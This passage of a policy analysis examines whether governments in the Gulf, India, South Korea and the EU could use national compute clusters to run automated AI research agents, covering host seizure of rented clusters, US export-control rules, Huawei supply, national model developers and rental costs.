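India's government subsidizes chips that private companies own and operate, which limits its control over them. Officials can choose which projects get subsidized computing, but they can't tell Yotta, one of these companies, to stop serving a customer and run a ministry's agents instead. If Yotta refused a project, the ministry would have to use providers without B200s.

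Under the latest tender, the government itself would rent 10,000 chips, so it would not need to seize anything to run research agents.

American operators have less influence in India than in the Gulf. In a group of countries that includes India and South Korea, Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects without an identifiable American or Chinese operator. The part of the Indian pool that comes from Google's cloud is an exception. Google makes, owns and operates those chips, so a ministry's agents would depend on its consent.

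### If a host government took over a rented cluster

Suppose a government hosts 100,000 GB300 chips, the planned size of Stargate UAE's first phase. A local company owns the building, an American company operates the machines, and an American AI developer rents all of them. The government wants to run its own research agents on Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it orders the operator to hand over the cluster.

On the first day, police can secure the building and order local employees to stay at work, but they can't make engineers in California send the passwords. Unless the government has already cut the outside network links, the operator can lock its accounts from abroad, and the tenant can stop its jobs and delete its models. If the links have been cut, the tenant's models will still be on the site, probably encrypted. A government that wanted to steal a model would do better with months of quiet access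 than with a raid, which warns the tenant. Meanwhile, Washington can order every American company involved to stop helping, and the Anthropic case shows that such an order can take effect the same day.

By evening the government would hold about 1,400 undamaged racks but few of the passwords. Copying in the new model's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take about two minutes over a 100-gigabit line. It would take longer to reset the servers, install new system software and rebuild the network that joins the racks, all while keeping the liquid cooling running. Engineers who already run clusters for the state could probably do this for a few racks within weeks. A country that had always left operations to foreigners would need more time.

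By the earlier estimate, 1,400 agents in long sessions would need about 1,000 GB300s, which fit in 14 racks. So after a month, the government could have an agent fleet even if its engineers had restored only 1 percent of the cluster. With 10 percent, or about 140 racks, it would have roughly 25,000 H100-equivalents, which is probably the least that an open-weight developer uses for research.

During the same month, Nvidia would stop repairs and updates, and the US government would probably block new chips for the whole country. The tenant would claim damages, and lenders might demand their money back. Other American companies would have to decide whether to keep building there. None of these measures would turn off the captured chips. The most effective countermeasure at that stage might be an offer, such as restoring supplies if the cluster were returned within weeks.

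By a rough estimate, the cluster would stay useful for about two years without spare parts. This assumes that a tenth of the chips would fail each year, which is a guess, and that technicians would use parts from broken racks to repair others. The original 253,000 H100-equivalents would then fall to about 228,000 after one year and 205,000 after two. At the recent rate of growth, an open-weight developer's range would rise to between 65,000 and 260,000 after one year, and to between 170,000 and 680,000 after two. The cluster would never match a frontier laboratory, whose research already takes at least 1.3 million.

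The country would suffer larger losses outside the building. It would have no legal supply of new American chips for its universities, companies or armed forces, and it might also lose access to American models. Chinese chips could replace some of the supply if China had enough to spare. For the UAE, which has come under Iranian attack and hosts American troops, the damage to its military relationship with Washington would probably matter more than the loss of chips and models.

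More plausibly, the government could ask for 14 or 140 racks as a condition of the next building permit or power connection. The tenant would lose between 1 and 10 percent of its capacity and might well agree, though Washington could still object to how the government used the racks.

### Location or dependence

People who think location gives real power often compare computing with oil. Lehdonvirta told the New York Times that producers of computing could gain the kind of influence that oil producers have had, according to ITPro. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) has the phrase "lessons from the fight for sovereign oil" in its title. The history of that fight is relevant to a government considering a seizure. After Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, British technicians left, a boycott stopped most exports, and a coup removed the government in 1953. Saudi Arabia instead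 bought out the American owners of Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980, and kept the owners' expertise and the company's customers.

Seizing a compute cluster differs from Iran's seizure of its oil industry in two ways. A government running research agents needs no foreign buyers, so a boycott of the cluster's output would not hurt it as the oil boycott hurt Iran. But a chip loses much of its relative value in two or three years, while oil in the ground stays useful for decades. A seizure would therefore be easier for the government to withstand at first but much less valuable in the long run.

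The host's leverage also depends on what the tenant uses the cluster for. In an interview with Walker (2026) in *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia*, Janet Egan of CNAS argues that training gives a host more leverage than inference. One likely reason is that a large training run ties up a site for months and is hard to move, whereas a company can send its customers' requests to another data center within minutes. OpenAI would suffer more from an interruption in Abu Dhabi if it were training a new model there than if it were only answering users' questions.

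The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* argues that Australia mistakes data centers on its soil for sovereignty and will depend on the United States for the best AI no matter what it builds. The argument is strong for a country that wants frontier models, because only American and Chinese companies make them. It is weaker for a country content with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it can download once and keep. Such a country still depends on foreign chips, but its chip supplier gains power over it slowly, as the country's equipment ages and its rivals buy more chips.

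Some researchers favor a position in between. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependence layer by layer, diversifies its suppliers and makes its systems easy to move. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that rules also need some computing power behind them, because whoever controls the chips can ignore a government that has no fallback. It proposes a deliberately small amount of pooled public computing. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* similarly advises governments buying from large technology companies to widen their choices without losing access to the most advanced systems.

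How quickly automated research produces results determines how much a cluster's location matters compared with dependence on suppliers. A government can use the chips already on its territory for about two years, but suppliers and their governments decide whether it gets more. If an open model could do nearly all of the work and the resulting loop sped up as sharply as Chan and colleagues think possible, two years might be enough, and threats to withhold future chips would matter much less. With models like K3.1 Pro, which still need human researchers and ever more compute for experiments, a government that lost its suppliers would soon fall behind.

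The premise is therefore strongest where the state can use the chips without breaking anyone's contract. Germany and the EU can decide what JUPITER runs, South Korea can assign the chips it has bought, and India will be able to assign the time it buys in its latest tender. Saudi Arabia can direct whatever Humain has not rented out. The UAE can direct its government cloud and, until American investors take over, probably G42's own clusters. It can't direct Stargate UAE in ordinary times, and it would lose far more by seizing that cluster than the thousand or so chips it needs for an agent fleet are worth.

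## What US export rules allow and forbid

US law governs most of the chips in these programs, even those made in Taiwan and installed in Saudi Arabia. The sixth premise is that the law allows governments to use those chips for automated AI research. No published US rule forbade this in December 2026. But some governments can buy chips freely while others need US permission, and the conditions of that permission are mostly secret.

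The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces US export rules. Its latest documents use the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attributes the change to an executive order in a footnote. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an AI chip, and the new term does not mean that the AI is more capable.

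### How a US rule reaches a chip in Riyadh

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan and another company builds them into servers. If Humain orders these servers for a data center in Riyadh, they may never enter the United States. US export law still applies because TSMC makes the chips with American equipment and software. Under the "foreign direct product rule", the law covers a foreign-made item if it comes directly from certain American technology, or from a factory that relies on such technology. For advanced AI chips, the rule applies whatever the destination. The government extended the rule to more foreign-made items in December 2024, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

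The chip also has to be fast enough. BIS measures speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The strictest controls on data center chips generally start at a TPP of 4,800.

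Shipping the chips from Taiwan to Riyadh therefore requires an American license, and transferring them to a different user inside Saudi Arabia can require another. TSMC and the server builders comply because they depend on American technology that the US government could withhold.

Saudi Arabia could not easily avoid these rules by designing its own chip, because TSMC would probably still have to make it. Chip factories have to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data center chip unless BIS has approved or authorized the designer, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since November 2026, designers in countries that need licenses have had fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

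### Country groups

BIS sorts countries into overlapping groups, and three kinds matter most for AI chips. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia. Group D:4 covers countries where BIS worries about missile technology, including Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Since 2023, BIS has used this group to decide where chip exports need a license, though concern about missiles has little to do with AI. Groups A:5 and A:6 are for allies and other trusted partners, including India, South Korea and the members of the EU.

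Buyers in D:4, D:5 and D:1 (a group of countries that raise other security concerns) need a license unless their country is also in A:5 or A:6. A company also needs a license, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Seoul therefore needs a license to buy GB300s, while a Korean startup there can buy them without one.

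BIS introduced the headquarters test in November 2023, and many companies later seem to have doubted that it still applied. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that it did, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* (2026). Genuine data center operators who already had such chips could keep using them for the time being, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

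### From a worldwide rule to separate deals

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required export licenses for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies would have had nearly free access. Most other countries, including India and the Gulf states, would each have had a basic allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with more available to approved data center companies. The rule also created controls on the weights of advanced closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

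Companies were to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The administration has since made separate arrangements with the Gulf states.

The earliest of these approvals, for G42 and Humain in November 2025, came with security and reporting requirements. Each company is limited to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent, so a company that buys faster chips gets fewer of them.

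#### The UAE's upgrade

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of the missile group and into Country Group A:5, partly as a reward for its support in the war with Iran. Advanced chips still require a license unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects some press coverage that described the chips as license-free for the whole country.

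All Emirati government agencies are on the list, including the Ministry of Defense. So are eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are on it only until April 6, 2027, unless BIS extends their approval. (Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, give April 10, but the rule itself and Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* both give April 6.)

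The approval for government agencies is the most generous term any Gulf state has. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, so an Emirati ministry could in principle buy enough GB300s to match an open-weight developer's research without asking Washington. The approval excludes state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors and grantees, so a university doing the same research on a ministry grant might need its own approval. G42's status could also become a problem if a ministry hired the company to run its cluster after April.

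Other companies in the UAE can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, according to the Federal Register. BIS also says it will look favorably on license applications that involve MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company.

#### Qatar's 300,000 chips

On November 23, 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that it would authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 can go to Qai, the state AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate.

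The announcement gives a number of chips but no limit on their speed. If Qai bought 100,000 GB300s, it would have 253,000 H100-equivalents, well above what open-weight developers probably use for research today. If it waited for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which are worth about seven H100s each, the same number of chips would provide about 700,000 H100-equivalents, slightly above the projected range for those developers in December 2028. The actual agreement may define "advanced chips" more narrowly.

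Qai's joint venture with Brookfield could probably pay for that many chips, but Qatar has barely started building, and 2028 is only two years away.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy H100s could rent remote access to them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule, in force since November 19, closes much of that gap.

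The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen before, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

#### The threshold

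An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company that is based in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. The data center can be anywhere. In US export law, knowing about something includes being aware that it is highly likely, so exporters can't protect themselves by not asking. BIS reviews each application individually, so the rule is not a complete ban.

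In H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

At the usual conversion of 2.53 H100s per GB300, about 300 GB300s, or roughly four racks, would reach it. The true number may be nearer 200, or roughly three racks, because TPP uses whichever number format gives the highest score, and GB300s are especially fast with 4-bit numbers.

A Chinese company with 300 GB300s would have about 3 percent of the 25,000 H100-equivalents that the smallest open-weight developers probably have for research. It could run about 420 Kimi K3 agents in long sessions, but it couldn't train a competitive model in a reasonable time.

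#### Linked sites and later changes

An operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers count together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Ten sites linked this way that each provide a Chinese company with 100 H100s would therefore be over the limit. The UAE's possible network of smaller data centers would probably count as a single site if one operator ran it as a unified whole.

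The rule also applies to chips that have already left the factory. If a data center buys chips for local customers and later starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, the owner or operator needs a license. Operators who were already serving such companies before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to get one. Otherwise they could face restrictions on future chip purchases.

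An operator can't avoid this rule by putting Nvidia chips in a foreign-made server. US export law normally doesn't cover foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but this rule has no such exception. Its main exemption is for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

Operators also have to investigate who owns their customers. For example, a Singapore company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS makes significant but contestable claims about whether past arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. An operator that once had such customers may therefore want a lawyer to review its old contracts.

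#### What it changes for national programs

The rule doesn't stop a government from running Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own cluster, because Moonshot gets no computing power when somebody else runs a downloaded copy. A joint project would be riskier, since the rule covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company. A Saudi laboratory would probably need a license to let Moonshot's engineers run experiments on 1,000 GB300s, or to run experiments on Moonshot's behalf.

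It also limits who can rent a program's spare chips. For instance, an Indian provider with idle chips in the national pool can rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without a license but would need one to rent 800. The limit might leave a few more chips for the Indian government, though Chinese companies are only some of the possible customers.

The effect on Chinese developers could matter more. BIS wants to make it harder for them to train advanced models, and the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. If companies like Moonshot lose rented capacity abroad, their next models could arrive later or be less capable, which would also hold back any national program that depends on those models. Licenses and Chinese-made chips could replace some of the lost capacity.

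### Five more countries

Since November, exporters have also needed a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. BIS considers the risk unusually high that buyers there might pass chips on to someone who could not legally buy them. Companies headquartered in the US or with a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

In the best-known diversion case, US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

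None of the six programs in the table below is in these five countries, but the Commerce Secretary can add more countries without writing a new rule. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. Penalties could include import restrictions, new license requirements, a lower status in the country groups and bans on particular companies. Washington could therefore reverse the UAE's July upgrade.

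### The end of controls on model weights

The November rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. The repeal changes little for open-weight models because those controls applied only to closed ones. US export law generally does not restrict published information, so a Qatari ministry can download weights from Moonshot, or from Meta in California, without an export license.

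The US government can still restrict access to closed models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend two of them, even though BIS hadn't enforced the controls on weights for a year. A program that relies on closed models therefore can't assume that the repeal protects its access.

### Where each program stands

The table gives the published rules for six programs in early December 2026.

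| Program | Does a local buyer need a license? | Published limit on quantity |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Yes, except for government agencies, eight American companies, and G42 and Core42 until April 6, 2027 | None for the exempt buyers |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | 35,000 GB300s or equivalent for Humain |
| Qatar | Yes | 100,000 chips for Qai and 200,000 for American-run sites, through 2028 |
| India | No | None |
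| South Korea | No | None |
| European Union | No | None |

"Local buyer" excludes companies with a Chinese parent, which need a license in all six places. The remote-access rule also applies in all six.

US export law currently presents almost no obstacle for India, South Korea and the EU. Their governments can buy as many American chips as they can afford and use them to run research agents. The law would become an obstacle only if the US changed it or if their data centers took on large Chinese customers.

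Saudi Arabia has less room under its published approval. Humain's is worth about 88,000 H100-equivalents, toward the top of the range that an open-weight developer uses for research today. But Humain's plans for 2028 would leave it with up to 390,000 H100-equivalents after its known tenants took their shares, more than four times the published approval. It would need further permission for those chips, which it may or may not already have.

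### Whether any term bars automated AI research

The full text of the UAE rule doesn't mention automated AI research, and neither does the announcement of the Qatar deal. Law firms' summaries of the November rule list no ban on it either. The rules restrict chips by speed, destination and user, and they also restrict a few dangerous uses.

The banned uses include weapons of mass destruction, some missile work and some work for foreign militaries and intelligence services. The bans still apply to buyers who have permission to receive chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). They would not cover an ordinary project to make language models more efficient, but they could cover one that used research agents to design missile guidance, at least in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The UAE's upgrade removed some of the missile restrictions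 on that country.

There is no published ban on Chinese open-weight models either. CoreWeave, an American company, openly runs one of them, Kimi K3, on Nvidia chips, which suggests that US law doesn't prohibit the combination. The UAE has reportedly promised to cut its AI ties with China, and that promise could still cover such models, but nobody has published a definition of those ties.

#### What might be in the secret terms

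US law generally keeps individual export licenses confidential, so Humain's license could forbid the company to train models above a certain size, or to run Chinese models, without the public knowing. The Commerce Department says the Qatar deal has "rigorous security requirements", including rules on physical access, remote access and checks on customers' identities, and that earlier deals in the region had similar requirements. It has not published the detailed wording.

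The closest published example is a January 2026 Bureau of Industry and Security rule on selling certain chips to China. The rule requires buyers to screen their customers and keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. Applicants must also list remote users from eight places, including China, Iran and Russia. An outside laboratory must test every shipment to confirm what the chips can do.

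If the Gulf licenses resemble the BIS rules for chip exports to China, they mainly restrict who uses the chips. A government running its own agents on its own cluster would easily pass an identity check. But the Gulf deals cover much larger and faster systems than BIS would allow China to buy, so American negotiators had more reason to ask about training.

#### How quickly Washington could add a ban

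In the remote-access rule, BIS restricted a particular use of chips, set a threshold in TPP and applied the restriction to chips that buyers already had. It could in principle write a similar rule for clusters that run automated research agents.

The US government could change these rules quickly. BIS released the November rule on a Monday without first taking public comments, and it took effect that Thursday. A government that planned a two-year research program based on today's rules would be taking a real risk, even though chips already installed would keep working.

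Such a ban would be harder to write than the remote-access rule, because automated AI research is much harder to define than a company with a Chinese parent. The definition would have to cover a ministry's 1,400 agents but not a bank whose coding agents are improving its fraud detector. BIS would probably have to add a size threshold, and a program might then stay just below it.

### What monitors can check

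BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop buyers from passing American technology to others. In Qatar, BIS will monitor compliance with the security terms.

An inspector can check whether the chips are where they should be. A rack of 72 GB300s weighs more than a ton, so a large cluster would be hard to move unnoticed. Smaller servers are easier to hide or resell, which is one reason officials worry more about diversion in trading hubs like Singapore than at a single large campus.

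It is also possible to check who uses the chips, if the operator keeps honest records. Cloud companies have to know who their customers are to bill them. A customer can make this harder by hiding its real owner behind several shell companies.

Finding out what a customer does with the chips is much harder. From the outside, research agents look like any other coding agents, and their experiments look like ordinary small training runs. An inspector would need to read the agents' instructions and logs, which a government would probably refuse to share. The operator could see more, and an American one might report it. But a ministry that ran its own machines could do automated research for a long time without breaking any condition an inspector could easily check.

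### Huawei as an alternative

A government that couldn't get American chips, or didn't want to accept the US conditions on them, might turn to the Chinese company Huawei. Its Ascend 910C is about four-fifths as fast as an H100. One of Huawei's systems links 384 of these chips and has about 49 terabytes of memory, enough for 31 copies of Kimi K3's weights. The number of agents the system could serve would depend heavily on how well programmers had tuned the model for it.

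A program that bought Huawei chips would still be subject to American law. In May 2025 BIS warned that anyone using Ascend 910 chips without a license risked violating US export rules, because Huawei had probably used American technology to design or make them. The rules cover Taiwanese chips in Riyadh for the same reason. Washington can't easily punish a foreign ministry for ignoring the warning, but it can block chip sales to the ministry's country.

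The subject is sensitive. That same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would use Huawei chips in a national AI system, and the minister's office withdrew the remarks a day later.

Supply is the bigger problem. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Providing 25,000 H100-equivalents would take about 31,000 Ascend 910Cs, nearly a sixth of that total. Huawei has surely increased production since, but Chinese developers want the chips too. The remote-access rule will probably increase their demand by making it harder to rent American chips abroad, leaving fewer Huawei chips for export.

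Huawei could probably supply a small research project in a friendly country. It is much less likely to supply several Gulf states at the scale they want, especially if buying from Huawei meant losing access to Nvidia's chips.

### Arguments for looser and tighter rules

Supporters of looser rules point first to sales, since the Qatar deal alone allows exports worth tens of billions of dollars. The Commerce Department argues that the deal will strengthen America's lead in AI. Supporters also argue that selling to the Gulf could help security by giving Washington more information and influence than refusing would, because countries that buy American chips accept American inspectors and customer checks that don't come with Chinese chips.

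That argument depends on buyers being able to buy elsewhere. As long as Huawei can't fill large orders, the United States could probably demand stricter terms without losing many customers. The argument will get stronger if Chinese production catches up.

Supporters of tighter rules worry mostly about China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the remote-access rule, saying it closed a loophole that China had used for years. He said America's best chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). The Megaspeed case supports the view that checks on buyers in third countries have been too weak.

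Industry objects that export rules can become so demanding that nobody can sell under them. Morgan Lewis describes a heated debate in Washington over whether the existing conditions are too weak or already this strict. A small cloud company may find it hard to trace every customer's ultimate owner, so strict checks could favor large American ones, which can afford big compliance departments. More of the chips in the Gulf would then be in data centers that the host government doesn't control.

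Neither side says much about a friendly government that runs automated AI research for itself. Tighter checks on Chinese customers wouldn't prevent this, and looser limits on sales would make it easier. The UAE's exemption for government agencies would also make it easier, though the exemption seems to exist for reasons unrelated to AI research.

If Washington wanted to limit such programs, a cap on the number of chips would be easier to enforce than a ban on certain uses, because inspectors can count racks. A fixed cap also becomes more restrictive as developers grow. Humain's present limit would be enough to match the computing power a typical open-weight developer uses for research today. If recent growth continues, it would be only about half of what even the smallest of those developers would have for research in December 2028. Humain could then keep up only if the Commerce Department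 let it buy more chips.

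## Whether governments would use their chips for AI research

The seventh premise is that a government decides to give its chips to automated AI research. None of the programs described above had announced such a plan by early December 2026. A secret plan is possible, but the programs' published goals are about other things.

### What the programs say their chips are for

The UAE wants to have the world's first fully "AI-native" government by 2027, running on a sovereign cloud from Microsoft and Core42, according to *Sovereign AI*. India's mission emphasizes tools in the country's many languages. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) reports that Britain announced a sovereign compute strategy in June 2026 to support its own AI startups. Humain is a business, so it needs paying tenants.

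The Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, which 17 countries have endorsed, is the closest thing to an official plan for automated research. It covers access to data, computing power and research integrity, according to *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research* (Daws, 2026). But it is about using AI in science generally, so a government could follow it fully by buying AI tools for chemists, without trying to improve AI itself.

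South Korea's ambitions are the most relevant. Its government is running a contest to build a national AI model, and in August 2026 it narrowed the field to three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. Two will remain after a final round in early 2027, according to 박 (2026) in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*. The science ministry also wants a top-tier Korean model and is talking with other ministries about a new way to support one, according to 안 (2026) in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*.

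The ministry's scoring suggests that it wants more from the teams than technical strength. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, outside experts' judgments for 35 and users' ratings for 25. The users were 49 heads of AI startups and 185 members of the public, according to *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026). The ministry eliminated Motif Technologies, even though the team had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis benchmarks and a ministry official praised its results in coding and agent tasks, the skills that automated research needs most. A government looking mainly for automated researchers would probably have kept Motif, but the margins were small, so this is only modest evidence.

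### The national model developers

If a government did want automated research, it would probably give the job to an organization that already trains models.

| Developer | Recent model | Weights | Known chips for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI, UAE | K2 Horizon (September 2026) | 375 billion, 23 billion active | Not published |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | ALLaM (2025 version) | 34 billion | Not published |
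| Sarvam AI, India | Its largest 2026 model | 105 billion | Allocation of 4,096 H100s for six months |
| Mistral AI, France | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | 675 billion, 41 billion active | 3,000 H200s |
| SK Telecom, South Korea | A.X K2 (July 2026) | 688 billion, 33 billion active | 512 B200s for 70 days |

#### The UAE's two institutes

MBZUAI is a state-backed AI university in Abu Dhabi. Its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) opened in May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, so it can hire people who don't want to move to the Gulf. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model, claimed results close to those of Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open model. K2 Horizon, which followed nine months later, is a family of six models, the smallest of which can run on a watch. (It has no connection with Moonshot's Kimi K2.)

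On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the largest K2 Horizon model scored 70.2 percent, compared with 77.9 for the Chinese open model GLM 5.2 and 80.5 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, according to IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*. Moonshot reported 88.3 for Kimi K3. A program that wanted only the best coding agent would therefore choose Kimi K3.

But K2 Horizon has three advantages for a research program. It isn't Chinese, which matters to a country that has promised Washington to cut its AI ties with China. It runs on a single server with eight H200s, a chip poorly suited to Kimi K3. And MBZUAI (2026) promises the training data, code and methods along with the weights, so research agents could repeat parts of the original training, change one thing and measure the difference without first reconstructing the recipe, as they would have to with weights alone.

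Abu Dhabi's other developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, trained its Falcon 180B model on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in 2023. The institute's more recent *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) presents a model that handles Emirati dialect and cultural references. The model is useful for public services, but it is a long way from automating research.

#### South Korea's teams

SK Telecom built A.X K2 with 512 B200 chips, which have about as much computing power as 1,160 H100s. That is less than 5 percent of what the smallest open-weight developers probably have for research. The model scored 35 out of 42 on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Edaily. The company next wants to build models with more than a trillion weights, and it plans to sell the technology to manufacturers, defense companies and biotech firms (Money Today, 2026).

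LG has the more ambitious research goal. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, said that a team that wanted to compete with the global leaders as an equal would have to build much larger models. Upstage is concentrating on ordinary users, through the web portal Daum, and on other Asian languages, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*.

#### Mistral, Sarvam and Humain

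Mistral is the most established of these developers, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats France as a borderline case because Mistral's training compute falls below the study's cutoff. Mistral is a private company, so the French government would have to pay or persuade it to take on a research program.

Sarvam has had access to more chips than SK Telecom used for A.X K2. Humain has the closest ties to its state, but its published model is much smaller than the others. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists model development as one of Humain's three lines of business, along with computing infrastructure and applications.

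All of these developers have good reasons to use research agents without being ordered to. Automated research in a national program would therefore most likely begin with a ministry assigning chips to a model developer, which then lets agents do a growing share of the work. The government would face a significant decision only when the developer asked for chips that other users already had.

### How far agents can replace researchers

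In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) expects most workers at a frontier AI developer in 2027 to be AI agents. He says people already spend much of their time on ideas and meetings while agents write and run the code. Yet his plan for a frontier laboratory in the middle powers, which would cost $65 billion over four years, still includes about 3,000 technical staff, 150 senior researchers and seven founders.

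The agents don't save more people because they do only part of the work. If agents take over 26 percent of a team's work, as they had at Anthropic by August, 100 researchers can do as much as about 135 did before (100 ÷ 0.74). At 90 percent, they could do the work of 1,000. This assumes that supervising the agents takes no time, so the real gain would be smaller. A country with 50 good AI researchers would have the equivalent of at most 68 at Anthropic's August level, and probably fewer with open models.

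Choosing problems is one of three parts of the work where people are hardest to replace. Agents can generate thousands of plausible ideas, but a program with chips for 14 experiments a day needs somebody to decide which ideas to test. Small laboratories can't tolerate as many bad guesses as large ones because they can run fewer experiments.

Evaluating results is even harder. A training trick can look good because the test questions leaked into the training data, or because a bug made the old method look worse than it was. A second copy of the same model may well miss the same mistake. Experienced researchers often become suspicious when a result is better than it should be.

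Large training runs also need engineers who have done them before. During a run like A.X K2's, chips fail, and the model's error rate can jump. Engineers then have to decide whether to continue, return to an earlier saved copy or change the settings, and a wrong decision can waste weeks of a cluster's time. Even a big laboratory does only a few runs of this size a year, so both people and agents have few examples to learn from.

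Money and chips alone don't solve this. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, suggest that Meta had plenty of compute and data but struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. They are more hopeful about other countries' chances of recruiting, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But many of the 87 left for the United States and would need a strong reason to return.

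### The rent from 10,000 chips

A government that takes 10,000 chips away from paying customers for a year gives up the rent on 87.6 million chip-hours (10,000 chips × 8,760 hours). The amount lost depends on the hourly rental price.

| Price per chip-hour | Where the price comes from | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Going rate for an H100 in 2024 | $175 million |
| $3.50 | India's one-month price for a B200, ₹308 | $310 million |
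| $7.80 | Anthropic's 2026 contract for Colossus 1 | $680 million |

The Anthropic contract is probably the best guide to what a large customer now pays for a whole cluster, though it may cover more than the chips. A Gulf state with modern chips and customers waiting to rent them would therefore probably give up roughly $500 million to $700 million in rent. India and South Korea would lose much less because many of their public chips are idle, and the cost of using an idle chip for research is mostly electricity.

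If the 10,000 chips were GB300s, they would provide about 25,000 H100-equivalents, just enough to match the research of the smallest open-weight developers. Those developers release their models for free, so a government could download one instead of spending $680 million to develop a similar model.

The research could still pay for itself by making other chips more productive. If agents found software that let each chip in a fleet of 100,000 do 10 percent more work, the gain would equal 10,000 extra chips, as many as the project uses, and the project would recover its cost within a year at any rental price. India's pool of 38,231 chips would need a gain of about 26 percent to recover the cost in one year, or 13 percent to recover it in two. Gains of that size are plausible on older chips, which programmers have neglected. But agents working on software speed need only a few hundred chips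 for their tests, so a small project looks like a good investment even for a government that doubts the rest of the argument.

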